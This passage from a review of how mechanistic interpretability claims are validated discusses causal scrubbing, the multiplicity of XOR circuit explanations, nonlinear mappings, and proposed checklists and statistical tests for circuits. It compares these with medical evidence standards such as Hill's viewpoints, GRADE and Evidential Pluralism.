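The average error is 2 before and after, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. But half of the individual errors changed by 2, so averaging the size of the change across all inputs gives 1 instead of 0. The post therefore recommends looking at individual inputs. One of the method's developers replied by suggesting that researchers treat causal scrubbing as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis, and pointed out that "false hypotheses can make true predictions".

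Another reply proposed comparing the altered model's outputs with the original model's outputs instead of the right answers. The developer objected that this would penalise an explanation for leaving out random noise that doesn't affect average performance. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain why a model does well on average. But the stricter comparison seems right for a claim about how a model produces its outputs, because a part that changes the outputs belongs in the explanation even if the changes average out.

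Causal scrubbing also tests each step of a hypothesis only by its result. If a hypothesis includes "sort the list" as a single step, that step passes whichever sorting procedure the model uses. To find out which, the researcher has to write the procedure's intermediate steps into the hypothesis. Similarly, swaps drawn from a dataset can't separate two properties that always occur together in it.

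### One small network, thousands of explanations

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in interpretability likewise rule out all but one explanation. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

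They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They then started from algorithms instead, and tried two formulas for XOR:

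(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Both fitted the network with an IIA of 100 per cent, and there were 159 perfect ways to map them onto its neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models may therefore have fewer competing explanations, since they have to do many things with the same components. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

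These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. They also tested circuits only for faithfulness, meaning that the circuit works by itself, so a circuit can pass with or without a superfluous neuron. Tests of completeness and minimality would presumably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but they would not help to choose between the two formulas, which both fit perfectly and are about equally simple. The researchers found the second formula because they looked for it. Researchers who study language models typically test one or two algorithms, so the absence of a known rival is weak evidence that there isn't one.

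### Mappings that can fit anything

The mappings in the XOR experiment assigned variables to neurons. In a language model a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform the activations. Let φ be an invertible function that turns an activation vector h into new coordinates. The researcher computes φ(h), replaces some coordinates with their values from another input, and applies φ⁻¹ to get an activation the network can process. If φ is a rotation, this patches the activation along a few directions, as in distributed alignment search.

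The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof needs several assumptions that they consider reasonable, including that every layer retains enough information to tell all the inputs apart and has, for each possible output, some activation that would lead to it. Roughly speaking, φ can then identify the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supply an activation that produces this answer, so φ carries out the algorithm and the network only passes on the result.

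Their experiments went further than the theorem by using networks that could not perform the task. The task was again to complete a sentence with the right name, and the algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. When φ was a flexible, trained neural network, the algorithm fitted Pythia models with random weights perfectly. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training, but with the most flexible φ, the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly from the start of training.

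Some algorithms still failed in practice. On the task with two matching or non-matching pairs, an algorithm that copies the first item scored about 50 per cent even with a flexible φ. Sutter and colleagues suspect their φ was too small for this algorithm.

Large probes have the same weakness. The most common remedy is to restrict φ to rotations, and researchers still rely on it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of Meta's Llama, keeps the model fixed and trains a φ that selects a small linear subspace. In the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model, a rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have learned part of it themselves. They would also miss anything that a model encodes nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that models encode some concepts that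 way. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear reading here but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations are also vulnerable to the subspace illusion.

Testing φ on new material is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on a theory of how models encode information. When the test sentences used names that did not appear in the training sentences, the flexible φ scored poorly. It had apparently learned something specific to the training names rather than how the model tracks names in general. Repeating the whole search on a network with random weights also helps.

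### Two reviewed mechanisms for one behaviour

Published accounts can conflict even after peer review, as they have for networks trained on group composition. A mathematical group is a collection whose elements combine to give other elements, just as two successive reshuffles of a pack of cards amount to a single reshuffle. The network receives two elements and has to predict their combination.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this in 2023, and Stander and colleagues reached a contradictory conclusion in 2024. According to Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, both papers had passed peer review and seemed credible. In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues brought the two accounts into one framework. Both accounts were partly correct, but because their methods differed, their results could not be compared directly.

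A simplified example shows how two teams can get into this position. Every reshuffle is even or odd, depending on how many exchanges of two cards it takes. Suppose part of a network tracks which it is. One team might say that the network gives each reshuffle a sign, +1 or −1, and multiplies the signs. The other might say that it sorts reshuffles into two classes and looks up which class a combination belongs to. Both teams will correctly predict the result of any swap of activations in this part. They disagree only if each also claims that the rest of the network works in its preferred way, and they would have to run the same tests on the same network to settle that.

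### The modular addition network

Modular addition is also a group operation, and here the evidence for one mechanism was unusually strong. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number n. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum proposed in 2022 that the network does this with a few key frequencies. At frequency k, each number a corresponds to an angle of 360° × ka/n on a circle, and adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of the remainder. For example, when n = 12 and k = 5, the number 7 has an angle of 1,050°, which is 330° after removing full turns, and 8 has an angle of 1,200°, which is 120°. Their sum is 450°, or 90°, which is the angle of 3, the remainder when 15 is divided by 12.

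Periodic patterns at these frequencies appeared in both the weights and the activations. Redwood Research cites ablations in which removing the key frequencies greatly increased the network's errors, while removing random other frequencies had no effect. Together, these results rule out rival explanations that either result alone would allow. If the network contained periodic patterns but didn't use them, removing them would do no harm. There would also be no obvious reason for a network that had memorised a table of answers to depend on a handful of frequencies.

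Later work has narrowed the claim but not overturned it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that different circuits can share one abstract solution. If that is right, an accurate description of one network's circuit may be wrong for another network, even though the abstract description is right for both.

We also can't assume that a large language model solves similar problems in the same way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* concludes that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year.

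### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that so many explanations fit. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict what the network does and help people control it. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

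The two XOR formulas support the pragmatic view. Because each has a perfect IIA, each correctly predicts what happens when someone swaps the values of its variables. Suppose an engineer wants the network to compute OR instead of XOR. Using the first formula, the engineer can find the neurons that hold NOT (A AND B) and fix them at the value for "true". This works even though the second formula fits the network equally well. The engineer would be wrong only to conclude that the first formula is the network's only algorithm.

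But a perfect score covers only the tested inputs. Two explanations that agree on all of these may disagree on others, and *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". This is the pragmatic view's main weakness for safety.

A chat model's refusals, for example, might depend on a concept of harm or only on certain alarming words. If all the harmful requests in the test set contain those words and none of the harmless ones do, both accounts predict every refusal, and swapping activations between the two kinds of request will support both. Either account is good enough for predicting refusals on similar requests, but building a safeguard against new jailbreaks requires knowing which is correct. Their predictions differ for harmful requests in innocent language and for harmless requests that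 use the alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Swapping activations between these two kinds of request would show whether the refusals depend on the harm or the words.

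## Judging by a fixed checklist

Someone has to think of a test that can distinguish a concept of harm from a list of alarming words, and researchers have little incentive to look for tests that their own explanation might fail. A checklist removes some of their discretion over which tests to run, because its requirements are set before the results are known.

Interpretability researchers have proposed two kinds of fixed checklist. A reporting checklist requires authors to disclose details such as the assumptions behind a causal claim, while a battery of tests requires the circuit or explanation itself to pass. Authors can satisfy a reporting item about robustness by writing "we tried only one set of prompts", but that disclosure would not help a circuit pass a test that requires it to work on several sets. A paper can therefore satisfy every item on a reporting checklist even if its explanation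 is wrong.

### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state the conditions under which their evidence supports a causal claim. They call these conditions identification assumptions, and their slogan is "Validation is not identification". Patching, for instance, supports a claim about a circuit only if the patch doesn't activate a dormant route through the model. A large patching effect can't confirm that the patch met this condition, as the learned direction in GPT-2 Small's MLP showed.

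They propose five requirements:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or only a claim of association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that is supposed to support it.
3. The main text has a numbered section of assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how their conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
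5. The authors discuss how their conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

The first two checklist items expose claims that readers could interpret in two ways. The third should reveal assumptions the authors hadn't noticed, and the last two show how much depends on each assumption. The fourth is easier to satisfy than it looks, because it requires only a sentence saying what finding would count against an assumption, not an experiment.

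Lin and Liu take econometrics as their example, where a paper that claims a causal effect normally states its assumptions near the beginning. This gave critics specific assumptions to challenge, though Lin and Liu don't claim that it ended the disputes among economists.

The practitioners' checklist by Joshi and colleagues is shorter and concerned mainly with wording.

| Item the authors fill in | Mistake it can expose |
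|---|---|
| The quantity measured | A claim too vague to test |
| The level of the method (association, intervention or counterfactual) | A probe presented as an experiment |
| The level of the claim | Causal wording that the authors didn't intend |
| Whether the method's level is at least as high as the claim's | A conclusion stronger than the evidence |
| Alternatives not ruled out | One circuit presented as the only one |
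| What the authors varied to test robustness | An effect that depends on one prompt template, random seed or ablation method |
| Where the result applies, and where it doesn't | A result for one model or task presented as general |

A paper that fails the comparison in the fourth row needs stronger experiments or weaker wording. But the comparison only works if people agree on the levels, and Joshi and colleagues don't apply them consistently. Their checklist places interchange interventions, in which a researcher swaps activations to test an algorithm, at the counterfactual level. The codebook for their pilot study places the same kind of swap at the intervention level. Suppose a paper uses swaps to argue that a layer "computes" a subtotal, a verb that the codebook treats as counterfactual. The paper passes the comparison only if swaps count as counterfactual evidence, so authors who fill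 in the form for their own paper will probably classify them that way.

### What Lin and Liu found in published papers

Lin and Liu tried their ideas on ten papers about circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One coder answered four questions about each: what kind of claim the abstract makes, whether the main text states its identification assumptions, whether the authors test anything that could refute the claim, and whether they offer a validation score in place of an assumption.

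None of the ten papers had a section on assumptions, though six discussed some. The coder judged that no paper fully tested falsifiability. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness as evidence for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three partly did so. The other two critiqued the methods. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so they don't present these counts as estimates for the field.

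In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people coded each paper independently. The table gives the share of papers on which they chose the same answer, and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts that share for agreement expected by chance.

| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | 80% | 0.56 |
| Assumptions disclosed | 57% | 0.26 |
| Falsifiability | 77% | 0.52 |
| Score in place of an assumption | 77% | 0.43 |

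Two coders who both answer "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). On the last question, the published figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 60 per cent of the papers. The coders agreed on about 77 per cent, so kappa is 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43.

Settling each disagreement with the more lenient code gives 19 of 30 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, and using the harsher code gives 26. Under the lenient rule, the share ranged from two of the seven papers on activation patching to all six on sparse autoencoders. Another coder reviewed all 30 papers, and agreement with the lenient result was poor, with a kappa of 0.25 on substituted scores and 0.08 on assumptions.

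A more basic problem with the larger audit is that the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on assumptions and call this finding robust, but an abstract doesn't show whether the paper contains such a section. Agreement between the coders doesn't make the finding more reliable, because they all lacked the same information. Only the audit of ten papers, where the coder searched the main text, supports the finding.

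Some of Lin and Liu's descriptions of the audited papers are also doubtful. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads in their work on indirect object identification, although the circuit has 26. They also fault that paper for never considering the possibility of parallel pathways, but it reports the circuit's backup heads, and Joshi and colleagues cite it for this point. The work on subspace illusions, which Lin and Liu cite against the paper, came out later. Lin and Liu also attribute the features that Bricken and colleagues described in 2023 to GPT-2, but that work studied a small one-layer transformer.

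Lin and Liu's "No" for falsifiability in the Wang paper is debatable as well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) report in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that Wang and colleagues introduced tests of completeness and minimality that search for subsets of components. A circuit can fail such tests. Lin and Liu might reply that these tests only validate the circuit and don't test the assumptions behind it. Even so, a plain "No" would mislead a reader who saw only the scorecard.

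I would not reject the whole audit because of this. It is quite believable that interpretability papers rarely list their assumptions, and the ten papers are some evidence for this, but the exact counts deserve little weight.

### Auditing circuit claims with a language model

Lan and colleagues leave the list unfinished and want researchers to build it together on a shared platform, where they would post replications and negative results and debate each proposed guideline. Their examples pair a known pitfall with a check. The choice of corrupted prompt can change a patching result, so an auditor should look for results from several sets of prompts. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds can also produce different features, so a feature should recur across several training runs.

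In one invented example, auditors examine a study of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions. They inspect the prompts, confirm that the corrupted versions are realistic, and reproduce the main plots. They then notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead use the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", several components that the study called important have no effect or a negative one, and the auditors reject the central claim. The study had passed nearly every step, so counting the passed steps would have made it look sound.

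Lan and colleagues also built a small auditing tool, in which a language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and checks it for clear evidence of each of ten items, including sufficiency, necessity, comparison with null baselines and performance on held-out data. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the model marks the item as unmet.

Lan and colleagues report only one result, for a toy explanation of a circuit for indirect object identification. The explanation met eight of the ten items. It lacked evidence from multiple initialisations or seeds, and any exploration of ties in the pruning, where the search could equally well have removed a different component. These gaps are useful to notice because either could hide a second circuit that performs just as well. But one toy example can't show how often the tool is right, and they report no comparison with human reviewers. The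 disagreements among the seven language models in the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues are also a reason for caution.

The tool also checks only what an explanation reports, although its items sound like tests. It can establish that an explanation describes a comparison with random circuits, but not that the comparison was fair or that anyone ran it.

### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi and colleagues wrote tests to run on the model. In each of the three strict tests, the null hypothesis (the assumption kept unless the data contradict it) is that the circuit is ideal.

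- **Equivalence.** On each prompt, the researcher compares the circuit's score with the full model's. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins on between 40 and 60 per cent of prompts.
- **Independence.** The researcher removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of what remains still vary with the full model's scores. If they do, some information about the task survives outside the circuit.
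- **Minimality.** The researcher removes one connection from the circuit and measures the change. For comparison, the researcher adds random paths to the circuit and removes connections from those. A connection in the circuit should matter more than at least 90 per cent of the random ones.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that other researchers had compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known beforehand and could be used to check the tests themselves.

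| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Completing repeated sequences | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year ("from 1973 to 19…") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both circuits that fail everything come from GPT-2 Small. The two that pass something come from toy transformers.

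A pass means only that the data didn't contradict the ideal, which is more likely when there is little data. Suppose a circuit really beats the full model on 30 per cent of prompts. With 10 prompts, it would typically win three. A circuit with a true rate of 40 per cent would win three or fewer 38 per cent of the time, so the test would not reject the first circuit. With 1,000 prompts, the first circuit would win about 300, and the test would easily reject it. A checklist that required only a pass would therefore favour the smaller study. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

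The minimality test removes one connection at a time, so, like a single ablation, it can wrongly dismiss a connection when another can do the same job. The backup heads in the circuit for indirect object identification may explain part of that circuit's failure on the test, but probably not all of it, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of its connections at once with little effect on faithfulness. They could remove around 50 per cent of the connections in the circuit that chooses a later year.

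The other two tests are easier to pass, because they compare the circuit with random circuits instead of an ideal. The sufficiency test requires the circuit to be more faithful than 90 per cent of random ones, by a margin that is unlikely to be luck. With 100 random circuits, that means beating at least 96. The two circuits from GPT-2 Small passed even when the random circuits were 90 per cent as large as the whole model.

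A circuit passes the last test, partial necessity, if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. But for the two in GPT-2 Small, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the researchers replaced activations with values from a corrupted prompt, but not when they used zeros. A requirement that "removing the circuit impairs the task" therefore leaves out how the activations are replaced, which can decide the result.

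### Axioms for a whole explanation

A circuit specifies which parts of a model matter. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (ICML 2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues set requirements for explanations that also specify what each part computes. They divide the model into consecutive steps and write the explanation as a program with the same number of steps. One function, α, translates the model's activations into the program's symbols, and another, γ, translates symbols back into activations. The explanation must satisfy four axioms.

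| Axiom | What the researcher does | What should match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Runs the model and the program separately up to a given step | The symbols at that step |
| Component equivalence | Gives one step of the program the model's own translated input | The symbols after that step |
| Prefix replaceability | Replaces all the model's steps up to that point with the program's | The model's final output |
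| Component replaceability | Replaces only that one step | The model's final output |

Each axiom holds with an error rate ε, the probability that its two sides differ on a random input. The researcher estimates ε by counting mismatches on test data.

Checking the steps one at a time isn't enough, because errors add up. If each of 10 steps is wrong on 2 per cent of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as 20 per cent. With 50 steps, the individual checks would guarantee nothing. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' well-known 2023 analysis of modular addition had evidence similar to what the two component axioms require, but none for the prefix axioms.

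Their case study shows what the axioms about internal steps can detect. They trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be made true. In their explanation, the first block of the model reads the formula clause by clause. The second block tests combinations of true and false values for the variables, using 34 neurons that each respond to certain combinations. If any of these neurons is active enough, the model answers that the formula can be made true.

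They described what the neurons do in two ways. In the simpler description, a neuron becomes active if any combination on its list makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, in which a combination can also make the neuron less active.

| | Simple version | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Error in the final answer after replacing the model's steps | 0.3% | 1.3% |

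The simple version is worse at describing the model's intermediate state, which is what the explanation is about. Only the first two axioms reveal this, and someone who looked only at the final answer would prefer the simple version.

The axioms still leave several decisions to the researcher. When the program's symbols are continuous numbers, as in modular addition, the researcher has to decide when two values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues treated values at the second step as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, and found perfect agreement, with an upper bound of 0.000335 on ε. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, ε for that step was 1, the worst possible result. They describe a trade-off in which the first rule ignores variation that has no effect on the output, but makes the axiom a weaker test of what happens inside the model. A checklist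 with only the entry "satisfies component equivalence" would cover both results.

The axioms also set no general limit on ε, and their proposers describe them as necessary but perhaps not always sufficient. So someone still has to decide whether an 18 per cent error is acceptable for the claim in question.

### Checklists in medicine

Medical researchers have used checklists for much longer and have studied how well they work. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (1999), Peter Jüni and colleagues applied 25 quality scales to the same 17 trials comparing two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They used each scale's total score to divide the trials into high and low quality.

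With six of the scales, the high-quality trials showed little difference between the drugs, while the low-quality trials favoured the newer one. With seven others, it was the reverse. The remaining 12 gave similar results for both groups. So a reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials could have reached either conclusion, depending on the scale. The total scores were not significantly related to the measured benefit, but one individual item was: whether the people who assessed the outcomes knew which drug the patient had received.

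There is good reason not to read much into a checklist total such as "eight out of ten". A total treats every item as equally relevant, and two checklists with different items can rank the same studies differently. These problems with totals are no reason to skip individual checks, such as whether assessors were blinded or whether a circuit beats random circuits.

A later trial tested whether reporting checklists make authors report more. In *A Randomised Controlled Trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE Guidelines* (2019), Hair and colleagues randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* to two groups. Authors in one group had to send in a completed checklist based on the ARRIVE guidelines, which set out what a paper on animal experiments should include. The journal treated the other group as usual. No paper in either group complied fully. Only the description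 of how the animals were kept clearly improved, with 74 per cent of papers in the checklist group meeting that item, compared with 52 per cent in the other group.

Lin and Liu want machine-learning conferences to add their requirements to existing submission checklists, which is close to what *PLOS ONE* did. The ARRIVE trial suggests that a checklist alone would change little, but it doesn't show what would happen if reviewers rejected papers that left out the required section.

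Lan and colleagues cite a different medical precedent, GRADE, which guideline writers use to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies with a low one. Raters lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or imprecision, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. The list of reasons is fixed, but raters have to judge how serious each problem is, and no single problem automatically disqualifies the evidence. GRADE is therefore a better precedent for structured judgement than for a rule that every item must pass.

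### What a fixed list achieves

The best argument for a checklist is that it makes omissions visible. When a paper never mentions a control, readers can easily overlook the gap, especially if the other results are impressive. They are much more likely to notice it if the checklist has an empty row for "random circuits".

A fixed list also limits a team's freedom to choose tests after seeing the results. If a false claim has a 5 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, a team that reports only the best result has about a 40 per cent chance of a pass. Fixing the test beforehand keeps the chance at 5 per cent. The list has to fix the details of each test too, because a team could also choose those after seeing the data. The rounding rule in the modular addition study and the replacement activations in the tests by Shi and colleagues each changed a result.

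Lan and colleagues are most concerned with outsiders, such as hospitals and regulators, who can't judge an interpretability paper by themselves. Anyone with access to the model can rerun a statistical test and should get the same answer. Reading a paper for its assumptions is harder, and agreement between coders who did this was low (a kappa of 0.26). Lin and Liu think this disagreement strengthens their case, because coders would not have to guess if papers stated their assumptions in a numbered section. That seems right for checking whether the section exists, but experts would still have to judge whether its contents are adequate.

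### Where it goes wrong

Authors can complete a checklist without thinking. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should have guidance on telling substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. Reviewers would then still have to rely on their own judgement, which a checklist was partly meant to replace.

Some items won't fit the claim. The item on multiple seeds makes sense if it means rerunning the search that found the circuit, because an unstable search may have missed an equally good circuit. If it means retraining the model from scratch, it has no bearing on a claim about GPT-2 Small alone. Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claim. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and would drop any that prove arbitrary. They argue that general methods such as patching and steering are likely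 to last, in reply to people who think the field is too young or changes too quickly for standards. The methods may last, but the advice about them has changed quickly. An item written in 2022 could easily have required a large effect from patching a learned direction, which work on subspace illusions later showed to be weak evidence.

Passing every item on a checklist can also create false confidence. Lan and colleagues themselves warn against this and describe an audit as one consideration among many. Méloux and colleagues' two formulas for XOR both scored 100 per cent on the same network, so either would pass as the network's algorithm on a checklist based on that score. Joshi and colleagues require authors to list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, which helps, but authors can list only those they have thought of.

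A strict checklist can also reject circuits that matter. None of the four circuits that researchers discovered in trained transformers passes all three strict tests. Yet Shi and colleagues conclude that these circuits are far from random, and the one for indirect object identification was more faithful than random circuits many times its size. "Fail" is the right verdict on the claim that this circuit alone performs the task, but it doesn't show that the circuit's 26 heads are irrelevant.

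## Judging by weighing mixed indicators

The circuit for indirect object identification failed strict tests but did better than random circuits. Someone who weighs the evidence would count the failures against the circuit and its lead over random circuits in its favour. Doctors had to reason this way about smoking and industrial dust, because they could rarely experiment on people and every study they had was imperfect.

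### Hill's nine viewpoints

In *The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 lecture on occupational illness, Hill asked when we can conclude that something in the environment causes a disease it is associated with. He offered nine things to consider: the strength of the association, its consistency, its specificity, whether the supposed cause comes first, whether the effect grows with the dose, biological plausibility, coherence with known facts, experimental evidence, and analogy with other cases. He did not believe in "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" and thought none of the nine indispensable. He meant them to help people decide whether some other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect.

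Strength of association is a good example. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at 20 to 30 times the rate. If some other habit explained this difference, it would have to be so closely tied to smoking, and to the amount smoked, that researchers should easily have found it. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers. Hill thought there was good evidence that smoking caused these deaths too, but found it much easier than with lung cancer to imagine that diet or lack of exercise was responsible.

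A case can also be convincing when several of the nine are missing. Hill described a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with a fraction of one. Deaths from causes other than cancer were slightly below the expected number. All the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes, and there was no excess among men who joined after changes to the refinery in 1923. There was no second refinery to compare, and nobody had identified the substance responsible. Hill still readily accepted that the work had caused the cancers, because the effect was so large and so specific.

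Höfler points out in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* (2005) that many people have since used the list as a checklist. Höfler does think Hill missed one genuine requirement, that a cause must come before its effect.

### The viewpoints applied to a model

Hill was writing about disease, so the table translates his viewpoints into questions about a model's internals. The translation and the right-hand column are original to this reference.

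| Hill's viewpoint | Counterpart in a model | Mainly evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Ablating or patching the component changes the output far more than a matched control does | Difference-making |
| Consistency | The effect recurs with other prompts and ablation methods, and in other models if the claim covers them | Difference-making |
| Specificity | The intervention changes the behaviour in question and leaves others alone | Both |
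| Temporality | The signal appears at an earlier layer or token position than its supposed effect | Both |
| Biological gradient | The behaviour changes steadily with steering strength, or with the activation's value in ordinary runs | Difference-making |
| Plausibility | A component of this kind could carry out the proposed step | Mechanism |
| Coherence | The account fits what researchers know about the weights, the training and other circuits | Mechanism |
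| Experiment | An intervention on the component changes the output | Difference-making, and mechanism if the experiment separates rival accounts |
| Analogy | Researchers have found a similar mechanism in a similar model | Mechanism, weakly |

Of Hill's criteria, experiment transfers best to interpretability. Hill could appeal to it only occasionally, but interpretability researchers can intervene on a network as often as they like and rerun it under identical conditions. Temporality also transfers well, because a later layer can't affect an earlier one within a single pass through the model, which immediately rules out some causal claims. Applying it to long answers takes more care, because the text the model has already written becomes part of its input. A feature that becomes active after the model has written "I'm sorry" may be an effect of the refusal.

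The strength of an effect is of limited use as evidence. Hill argued that only a large confounder could explain away a large association, but an experimenter who sets the activation has already ruled out most confounders. The usual worry about a large ablation effect is that the ablation damaged the whole model. The size of the effect also depends on the rest of the model, since backup heads can hide most of a head's contribution. Höfler cites a similar point from Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland, who note that the strength of an association depends on how common the other causes of the disease are in the population.

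In *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) compare the nine viewpoints with newer approaches to causal assessment and warn that confounding can easily produce a dose-response relationship. In steering experiments, general damage to the model can produce one too. If a strong enough push in any direction makes the model less coherent, and an incoherent model gives fewer usable answers to harmful requests, then harmful answers will fall steadily as α rises, whatever the direction represents. The absence of a dose-response relationship is also inconclusive, because a neuron near the flat top of its response curve hardly reacts to more input.

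Hill warned against insisting on specificity, the expectation that one cause has one effect. Milk used to spread diphtheria, typhoid and several other diseases, so anyone who insisted on specificity would have wrongly ruled it out as a cause. Attention heads and features often have several functions too. Shimonovich and colleagues prefer negative controls, which are outcomes that the supposed cause should not affect. In an example that Höfler takes from Weiss, helmets should prevent head injuries but not injuries to the rest of the body. If riders who wear helmets have fewer injuries of both kinds, they are probably more careful riders.

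Plausibility depends on what people already believe. Hill quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd to blame typhus on vermin, but vermin do spread it. A network that adds numbers by combining angles would have seemed about as absurd to anyone who expected it to add the way people do. Interpretability researchers have one advantage in judging plausibility, because they can examine the weights to see whether one component can use another's output.

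Of Hill's criteria, analogy transfers worst to interpretability. After thalidomide, Hill would have accepted weaker evidence against another drug taken in pregnancy. But even when two models do the same task, they may not use the same mechanism. Small networks use angles to do modular addition, while Llama apparently uses base-10 addition for similar problems. Shimonovich and colleagues found analogy and coherence of limited use in epidemiology as well.

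More generally, Höfler argues that applying most of the viewpoints requires assumptions about a whole system of causes, and that their value falls towards zero as that system becomes more complex and less certain. Language models are complex, but their computation graph is known exactly, so this objection is weaker for claims about what a particular head does than for claims about a concept such as harm, where nobody is sure which activations are involved.

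### Evidential Pluralism

Hill left open how much anyone needs to know about a mechanism. Whether the whole causal chain had to be unravelled, or only a few links, would "depend upon circumstances". Russo and Williamson took a firmer position in 2007, when they argued that causal claims in the health sciences rest on "evidence both of physical mechanisms, and of probabilistic dependencies". Later work developed this thesis into Evidential Pluralism, which Shan and Williamson, in *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* (2023), state in two parts:

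- To establish a causal claim, one normally needs to establish that the supposed cause and effect are appropriately correlated, and that some complex of mechanisms involving the cause is responsible for the effect and can account for the extent of the correlation.
- To assess a causal claim, one therefore normally needs to assess the relevant association studies and mechanistic studies, where these are available.

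A and B are "appropriately correlated" if they still depend on each other after researchers account for every potential confounder, meaning any variable that might plausibly explain the association. An association study measures A and B together, and can be an experiment. A mechanistic study looks for features of whatever links them. The same study can be both, for different claims. For example, suppose an experiment tests whether a harm signal changes a refusal signal. It is an association study for the claim that the harm signal affects the refusal signal, and a mechanistic study for the claim that the harm signal makes the model refuse.

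Evidence of a correlation or a mechanism is usually not enough by itself. Two things can be correlated because of a common cause, chance or unrelated trends, as with British bread prices and the sea level in Venice, which have both risen over time. A mechanism can exist without making any overall difference. For example, one attention head might write the right name into the residual stream while a later head lowers that name's score by the same amount.

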